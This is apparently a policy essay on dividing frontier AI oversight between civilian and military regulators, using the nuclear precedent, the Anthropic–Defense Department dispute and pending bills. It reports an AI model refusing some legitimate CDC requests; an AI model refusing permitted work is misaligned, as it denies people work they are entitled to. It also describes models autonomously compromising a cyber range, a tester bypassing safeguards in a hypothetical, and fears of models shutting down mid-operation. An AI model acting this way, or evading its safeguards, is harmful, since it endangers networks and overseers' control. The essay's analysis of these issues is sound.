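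Britain separates testing models from the power to block them more clearly than the United States does. The UK AI Security Institute tests many of the same models and helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before the release. The institute belongs to the technology ministry, which also promotes the British AI industry, but a different ministry handles export licenses. A company can therefore show the institute a weakness without revealing it directly to the department that could ban its product. The institute cannot block a release itself, so if it found a dangerous model, it would have to persuade the company or other parts of the government to act.

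## How far frontier AI can be divided into civilian and weapons programs

Governments can divide testing, promoting and blocking AI among different offices, as Britain has partly done. Dividing the technology itself into civilian and military programs is harder. The 1974 Act did not divide nuclear work this way, but officials could usually tell whether a plant made electricity or bombs, so Congress could decide which plants needed a license. Five features of nuclear work made it possible to tell them apart, and frontier AI has few of those features.

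### Five features that made nuclear work divisible

| Feature | Nuclear work | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce, countable material | Plants account for uranium and plutonium by the gram | Chips are scarce and countable, but anyone with a copy of a model can make more copies |
| Distinct grades | Enrichment levels distinguish most reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium | No agreed measure separates civilian models from military ones |
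| Dedicated sites | Pit factories make only weapon parts | The same data centers can train and run models for any kind of customer |
| One customer for weapons | The US government | Companies sell much the same models to the public, businesses and armed forces |
| Secrecy from the start | Restricted Data | Researchers published many of the basic methods, and many models are free to download |

The difference between nuclear material and model weights probably matters most. Weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model responds, and anyone with a copy can run and modify the model. An inventory may eventually reveal that uranium has been stolen from a fuel plant, but copying weights leaves the originals intact, so the company has to notice the copying itself. It can guard the weights, and because the files are large, it can limit how quickly anyone could send them out of its network.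 But recovering a stolen copy achieves little if the thief has already made others.

The nearest equivalent to an enrichment level is the amount of computation used to train a model. In 2023 President Biden required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a rule that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Such a threshold is fairly easy to apply, but it measures the scale of the training rather than the model's purpose. It also goes out of date, because AI developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation. A threshold that covers the dangerous models one year may miss them a few years later, whereas uranium enriched to 5 percent will still need further enrichment in ten years before it can be used in a bomb.

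The nuclear power industry adapted technology that the government had first developed for bombs and submarines. In AI, the armed forces are adopting products made for civilian use. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, wrote in its January AI strategy that it could not work with models that were "months or years old". It wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. It also planned to take advantage of the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors were putting into AI.

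Secrecy would come too late for much of the technology. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Congress could classify new military work, but not methods that students already learn from textbooks. Export controls also fit AI poorly. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, quoted by the Cato Institute, argue that these controls were meant for discrete transfers of static information, such as blueprints. A model produces a new answer for each user, and nobody knows in advance what all the answers will contain.

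### HAWK and the hardest cyber range

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find a weakness in HAWK, a method for making digital signatures. These signatures prove who sent a message or software and that nobody has changed it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The model worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, and found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that the finding does not affect any system in use. HAWK's designers then withdrew HAWK, as Wetmore reported in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026).

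This was useful civilian research, because cryptographers want to find such flaws before anyone relies on a new standard. But the result was defensive only because the researchers published the attack. Codebreakers at an intelligence agency do the same kind of mathematics, and they might have kept the flaw secret and waited for other countries to adopt HAWK.

Other models have similar abilities. In a test of 191 cryptography tasks, five models each broke 65 to 86 percent of the easier schemes and six to 12 full-strength ones, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2026). Human checking still slows the work, since two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that one of Anthropic's results was correct.

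The second example is about breaking into computer networks. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practicing attacks. This one simulated a well-protected company network, and the two OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed. The institute had not deliberately planted a way in, and both models did original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict in June, never succeeded.

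The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. A real company with alert security staff would probably be harder to attack. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security firm Irregular, also found a large improvement. The success rate on challenges that Irregular rated hard rose from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

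A company can use this ability to test its own defenses, a military cyber unit to attack an enemy, and a criminal to demand a ransom. Because all three would want the model to do much the same things, a regulator could not tell from the model alone which of them it was for. An inspector who found a factory shaping plutonium into pits, by contrast, would know at once that it was making weapons.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

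The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen when a military depends on a product a private company developed mainly for civilians. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed Claude Gov to analyze foreign intelligence and take part in offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

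The department accepted this arrangement at first. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. During talks that fall about a new military platform, the department told Anthropic that it had to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

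On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf and called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

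Anthropic's chief executive accepted that autonomous weapons might become critical for national defense, but argued that current AI was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI's use in surveillance. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

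Hegseth saw the refusal as an attempt to gain "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The ban affected both successors of the AEC. The next day, the NRC refused a request to use a Claude model. The NNSA, which had been testing Claude, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

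The department then formally labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic (2026) had to challenge the label in two courts. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, had written a four-page memo to justify the label, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. A deployed model doesn't change on its own, and the department and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it. By then the government had backed away from its claim about hidden access and argued mainly that it did not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company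 for its public criticism. She noted that on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to Amodei in an email about the contract, "we are very close here".

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by 2 to 1 on September 25. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government in that case, had similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold technology or attach conditions to it can endanger an operation even if the supplier has no wish to sabotage it.

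On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

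The evidence for sabotage was weak, but the government had a better argument about training. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and because those refusals are built into the weights, they persist even on a military network that the developer can't reach. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in a mild version of this problem that Anthropic worked with the agency to fix. The Defense Department could test for such refusals itself, and it could buy from another company. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, so it is hard to see why it needed to do more than switch suppliers.

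The nuclear weapons program largely avoided this kind of dispute. DuPont ran the Savannah River plant for the AEC but had no say in how the military used the bombs, because the government owned the plant, the plutonium and the finished weapons. The Defense Department owns no frontier models, so it has to accept a company's terms, pressure the company to change them, or find another supplier. It chose to replace Anthropic and had completed about two-thirds of the transition by June 2026, according to MeriTalk.

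Even then, the government kept working with Anthropic. Lin cited April news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos. The Atlantic Council pointed out that the Commerce Department had kept its agreement to test the company's models before release. Some officials considered the company a security risk while others relied on it for security, and both groups were dealing with closely related models.

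### What companies and governments can keep separate

The dispute also showed that some division is possible. Claude Gov had different terms and safeguards from the commercial version. The commercial version could detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. The department also offers its staff a government version of Google's Gemini, according to Air University. Annett and Giordano describe plans to put xAI's Grok on the department's classified and unclassified networks.

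A classified deployment can be quite separate from the public product. The model runs on government-approved computers, the users have security clearances, and the developer may never learn what they ask. Once installed, the military copy could keep working even if the company changed its public version or went out of business. But the department would soon want a newer model, and would have to get it from a company that also serves the public.

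The armed forces can also adapt a model by training it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. In 2024 the company Scale AI fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 on military doctrine and the laws of war to make Defense Llama, a model for American national security users. The training data and the finished model can both stay secret. But Meta had released Llama's weights to the public, so other countries could fine-tune it too. Researchers linked to the Chinese army had already adapted an earlier Llama model for military use, which Meta's terms prohibited.

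Companies can restrict access or strengthen safeguards instead of changing the underlying model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to get prohibited hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. These measures separate customers fairly well while the company controls the weights, but they are less effective when competitors develop similar capabilities. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the UK institute's simulated attacks, and that the institute concluded the gains were not limited to one family of models.

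Chips and data centers offer a better point of control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can detect large computing facilities, deny people access to chips, and count the chips they have. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print their smallest features. By tracking and restricting chips, a government could slow a rival's AI program or find a secret one. But it could not tell from the number of chips whether a data center was training a medical assistant, a cyber weapon or a model that could serve as both.

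Nuclear work was never cleanly divided either, as the shared enrichment plants and the private naval fuel plants show. Since 2003 the Tennessee Valley Authority has made tritium, a gas that increases the explosive power of nuclear weapons, in a commercial reactor at its Watts Bar plant. The NRC licenses this reactor, which supplies electricity to ordinary customers and tritium to the NNSA. Regulators can therefore handle some overlap, but at Watts Bar they know which rods will make the tritium, and workers can count them as they go in and out.

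### Research on the nuclear analogy

Researchers who favor the nuclear analogy mostly compare uranium with chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material, and protect the weights of the most capable models from theft. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that verifying limits on large-scale AI development could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear agreements, but only if governments first prepare inspection methods that protect commercial and military secrets.

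Critics usually look at the models and the knowledge behind them instead. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares AI with electricity or the combustion engine, which armies use in many ways but which are not weapons in themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that trying to stop the spread of AI is a fragile policy, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. They prefer strengthening the defenses an attacker would have to overcome, such as computer security.

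These positions are more compatible than they look, since chips are scarce and model weights are easy to copy. A government could reasonably track chips without expecting this to stop anyone from obtaining older AI abilities. The analogy is weakest when people use it to suggest that there must be a military grade of AI that officials could recognize and restrict.

Some critics of military AI want more separation between military and commercial models. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) warn that commercial models contain personal data that could help an enemy with surveillance and targeting, and that using these models in military systems gives attackers new ways to attack those systems. They conclude that military AI may need to be insulated from commercial models altogether. In *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) add that people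 have used talk of an AI arms race to justify weaker safety standards than those for nuclear systems.

The proposed division is technically possible, because a military could build narrow systems from its own data, such as software that recognizes vehicles in satellite images. But the Defense Department wants general-purpose models because they can do many jobs that nobody planned for, and only a few companies can train the best ones. A government program to match those models would need huge numbers of chips and many of the researchers who now work for these companies. The department would also have to give up its aim of using every new model within a month of release.

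Most of the AI work that can be divided into civilian and military programs happens after the basic model has been trained. A government can keep its deployments, military data, fine-tuned versions and weapons systems separate from civilian ones, and it can run classified tests in secure laboratories. It can also reserve some chips and data centers. Basic research and the main training of a general-purpose model are much harder to divide, because they produce the abilities that all later versions share. Even if the government trained military models from scratch, attackers could still misuse or steal the civilian ones.

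## Four ways to divide AI oversight, tried on one model

Members of Congress have proposed several regulators for frontier AI since 2023, most of which would belong to a department that also promotes AI. The sponsors disagree about whether the regulator should be able to block a model's release, and few of their proposals address models that a company makes for the military.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

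Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley first proposed a regulator much like the NRC. In September 2023 they called for an independent body to license companies that make advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report incidents, according to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). The body could audit applicants and would run a public database of models and their failures. Its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. The senators did not mention military use. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

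In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The office would design a test, the developer would run it, and the office would have 90 days to review the results. The test would compare what a person could do with and without the model's help, and would cover only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The office could prohibit a release if it explained why, and the company could ask for a second review or appeal to the secretary of commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill expired at the end of that Congress.

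Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy (DOE) for their next plan. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, developers of models above the same threshold would have to take part in a DOE testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. DOE would send the developer a report but could not block a model for doing badly in the tests. Within 360 days, DOE would also recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

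The two senators were still pressing for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into public websites. They wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### Proposals from 2026

Congress has not passed any of the plans that members put forward in 2026:

- Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The largest developers would have to hire outside verifiers, whom a new under secretary of commerce would license. The secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for 45 days and then for 90 days at a time, and the developer could go to court, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.
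- Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, also from July, would create a risk board inside NIST. Developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release. The NSA would offer voluntary security guidance, and the bill gives it no stated power to refuse.
- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order a model shut down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
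- Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar began drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. They had not agreed on who should run the tests, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By late September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.
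- Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence and a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.
- Senator Maria Cantwell published principles in October, without a bill. NIST would set safety standards, and the government and outside groups would test models continuously, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

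Of the plans that name a regulator, the 2023 framework does the most to avoid the AEC's conflict of interest. Sanders's department might avoid it too, depending on what other duties Congress gave it. The Commerce Department, which would judge models under the Romney bill and the FRONTIER Act, runs a program to promote exports of American AI. DOE uses AI in its weapons laboratories, and a separate 2024 bill, the Department of Energy AI Act, would have directed it to promote AI across its missions. Under Warner's bill, the NSA would examine models it might also want to use for spying.

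These conflicts are milder than the AEC's because none of the agencies sells a frontier model. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, DOE could not refuse individual releases, so its conflict would matter more in the advice it gave Congress about permanent rules.

### A model that finds software flaws

A hypothetical case makes the designs easier to compare. Suppose an American company has trained a model that finds software flaws as well as a human expert and can write code to exploit them. During testing, the model found 300 serious flaws in widely used programs. The programs' makers have fixed 100 and are fixing another 100 each month. The company's safeguards stop nearly all requests for help with attacks, but one tester got around them in two days. The company wants to release the model in 30 days, and its closest competitor is about four months behind.

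The Defense Department also wants a copy of the model to use against enemy networks, so it has asked for a version that refuses far fewer requests. It will install that version on its own classified computers.

If the company keeps to its schedule, 100 of the flaws will still be unfixed on release day. If it waits 60 days, the makers will have fixed them all. Further delay helps only if the company uses it to improve the safeguards, or if the model is likely to find many more flaws. After about 120 days the competitor may release something similar. If it does, blocking this model will protect people much less.

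The four designs below are modeled on the AEC, the NRC with its exemption for military reactors, the 1978 export law, and Naval Reactors. In the last design, a company replaces the government office. The times are estimates based on the nuclear rules and the recent bills.

| | Combined agency | Independent regulator, government exempt | Licensor the president can overrule | Self-regulating company |
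|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the evidence | The agency's own staff | The regulator, and the public in part | The licensor and the security agencies | The company and anyone it invites |
| Who can refuse the public release | The agency's leaders | The regulator | The licensor or the executive branch | The company's safety director |
| How long it takes | No fixed limit | About 90 days | About 120 days, or at least 180 if the president steps in | A few weeks |
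| What the public learns | Whatever the agency releases | The decision and most of the reasons | The same, plus the president's reasons for any override | Whatever the company publishes |
| Who checks the military copy | The same agency | The Defense Department | The Defense Department | The company until delivery, then the Defense Department |

### One agency that develops and regulates

A federal AI agency could train its own models, supply the armed forces and license private companies. Its reviewers would have excellent help because they could ask colleagues who build models whether a company's safeguards were easy to repair, and many of them would already have security clearances.

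The agency would also have several conflicts of interest. If it had promised the Defense Department a version of this model, finding the model too dangerous would cast doubt on its own project. Its military staff might want to leave some of the 300 flaws unfixed so they could use them. If the agency had a competing model, it could gain from making the company wait. The AEC mostly lacked the last conflict because it did not compete with power companies for customers.

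Putting every function in one agency would not necessarily make decisions fast either, as the AEC's slow construction permits showed. A combined AI agency could probably decide in weeks if its leaders wanted the model on the market, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had moved quickly for that reason or because the case was easy.

### An independent regulator with government use exempt

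This design handles the public release best, as long as the regulator has a deadline. With the 90 days in Romney's bill, the regulator could make the company wait until the software makers had fixed the known flaws, then require better safeguards. It could publish its decision without the list of flaws or the tester's method. The company would know in advance what it had to prove and could go to court if the regulator refused approval.

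The military copy raises more problems, and the first is deciding when the exemption begins. Both copies come from the same basic model and may sit on the same company servers. If the exemption applied as soon as the company began work for the Defense Department, no outsider would check how well it guarded the military copy, which a thief would prefer to the public one because it would help with almost any attack.

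Congress could avoid this by starting the exemption only when the department takes its copy away. The NRC already does something similar when it regulates security at the private plants that make the Navy's fuel. But once the copy was on a military network, the department alone would decide whether it was safe to use. The regulator might block the public release while the company kept selling a more dangerous version to the government.

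### A licensor the president can overrule

Security agencies may know things that a civilian regulator does not. For example, the NSA might have learned that a foreign government was already using ten of the flaws, which would make it more urgent to get the model to defenders. In this design, the licensor would have to hear that evidence before deciding.

But the Defense Department would be both one of the advising agencies and a customer. It might oppose the public release to keep the model's abilities to itself, or support the release because a profitable supplier can build better models. Rules copied from those for nuclear exports would also let the executive branch veto the release, whatever its reason.

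To overrule a refusal, the president would have to sign an order and give reasons, as Carter did for the Indian fuel, so the public would know who had made the decision. That is an advantage over informal pressure, such as the White House request that got OpenAI to limit a release in June 2026.

Time is the main weakness. If Congress copied the 1978 deadlines, the company would get its answer at about the time its competitor was ready. An override could take six months or more, which is longer than OpenAI took to go from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Congress would have to shorten every step. Warner's 21 days may be enough for the security agencies to test a model, but it leaves little time to argue about the results.

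### A company that regulates itself

Naval Reactors shows what serious self-regulation would require. The company would need a safety director with a long fixed term, whom the chief executive could not fire for delaying a product, and inspectors who did not answer to the teams they inspected. The director and inspectors would understand the model better than anyone else. They could test a fix to the safeguards the day engineers finished it, and they might approve the release within weeks.

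But while a submarine's crew would suffer most of the harm from a mistake, a cyberattack would mainly hurt hospitals, businesses and others who had no part in the company's decision. Each week of delay would also shrink the company's four-month lead over its competitor, and the Navy had no such competitor.

The company would have little control over the military copy after delivery, as with Anthropic and Claude Gov, and the department would be unlikely to allow a supplier's inspectors on a classified network. The Naval Reactors approach might work better inside the department, with one long-serving official responsible for testing every military model. That official would at least be independent of the commanders who wanted to use the models.

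### The case for a separate regulator

The conflict of interest is the main argument for a split, but people use it against both companies that regulate themselves and government agencies. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organizations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for binding government standards because AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". That is an argument against self-regulation, not against giving the job to the Commerce Department or DOE. The AEC's record is better evidence for keeping the job away from those agencies.

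AEC officials withheld their own advisers' doubts about the Detroit reactor, even though they argued that a promoter has good reason to prevent a disaster. A defender of a combined agency could make the same argument, but a disaster may never happen, and the agency would be under pressure every week to keep its program on schedule.

Public trust is another reason to have someone outside the company approve a model. The organizations that signed ARI's letter complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. An approval is easier to believe when it comes from someone who could have refused and had nothing to gain from the release. Outside approval would also help the company, because hospitals or banks may hesitate to use a model that only its maker has approved.

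Others think AI should follow the usual practice for dangerous products. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that the United States has long checked products that affect public safety before their release. The executive director of CSET, a Georgetown University research center, told a House committee in 2023 that the government might need a new body to license AI software. Neither argument requires the regulator to be independent of everyone who promotes AI, but a new agency would at least start without an industry program to protect.

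A separate regulator also needs money and researchers, or it will depend on the people it regulates. The 2024 bill authorized $50 million for its review office. Even without adjusting for inflation, that is less than half the $125.4 million the budget office expected the new nuclear regulator to need in 1975, though the AI office would have had far fewer products to review. The FRONTIER Act may leave its regulator with even fewer resources. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, the bill creates the under secretary's office in one line of its definitions. That office would have 180 days to write several sets of rules.

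The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the checking to private verifiers. Each developer would choose and presumably pay its own, so a strict verifier might lose customers. The sponsors seem to have seen this danger, because the bill would require GAO to report every year on the verifiers' independence. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI argues that the government must do the first independent checks itself, because no private market for them exists yet. The regulator would then have to hire its own testers from the start.

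### The case against a separate regulator

Good testers are scarce, and the government already employs many of the people it needs. According to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers work at DOE's 17 national laboratories. A new agency would have to recruit from the laboratories or from AI companies, which can usually pay much more. In 1956, congressional staff made a similar argument against splitting the AEC.

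Romney's bill would have partly addressed this by having eight agencies, including the NNSA and the NSA, each lend the review office at least one employee for a year or more, and by letting the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal federal pay rules. Borrowed staff might be reluctant to offend the agency they would return to, but they could run tests without having the final say on whether a model is released. An aide who described Cantwell's plan to Roll Call suggested dividing the work by subject, with security experts testing whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons and outside groups testing whether AI agents deceive their operators.

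Some evidence is secret, which favors the agencies that already hold it. Testing a model for nuclear risks may require Restricted Data, and companies worry about their own secrets. A June 2026 news story on ArcaMax reported that Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that another bill's audits and data sharing could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk. Congress could still include outsiders by clearing more people. Warner's bill would have the Commerce Department sponsor every member of the risk board for a top secret clearance, including those from outside the government. The NRC has handled classified information for decades, though at Erwin it also used a military customer's secrecy to withhold far too much information.

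Speed has the most powerful supporters. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September 2026 that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and President Trump dismissed fears that AI might take over the world. In the hypothetical case, a delay past 120 days would cost a great deal and protect few people, which is a reason for strict deadlines, whichever agency has the job. A company may also wait longer without a clear procedure. ARI (2026) complained in August that the Trump administration was already holding up models "based on unspecified criteria".

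The hardest objection to answer is that the military sector would be exempt. A split like the one in 1974 would put the safer public model through months of review and leave the department that wanted the more dangerous copy to oversee it. GAO made much the same complaint about ERDA's facilities in 1977. A combined agency would not solve the problem, because it would be checking its own work. The better remedy is to add an outside reviewer for government models, with security-cleared staff and at least the power to demand a written answer, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had for nuclear weapons plants until 2026.

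The current bills differ on this point. The FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful federal activity" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a cyberattack that the Defense Department legally carried out with the model would not count. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines a release as giving anyone outside the company access to a model, with no exception for government buyers. It would therefore apparently require the company to join DOE's testing program before handing over the military copy. DOE could not stop the sale, but it could examine the model first, as a department separate from the customer.
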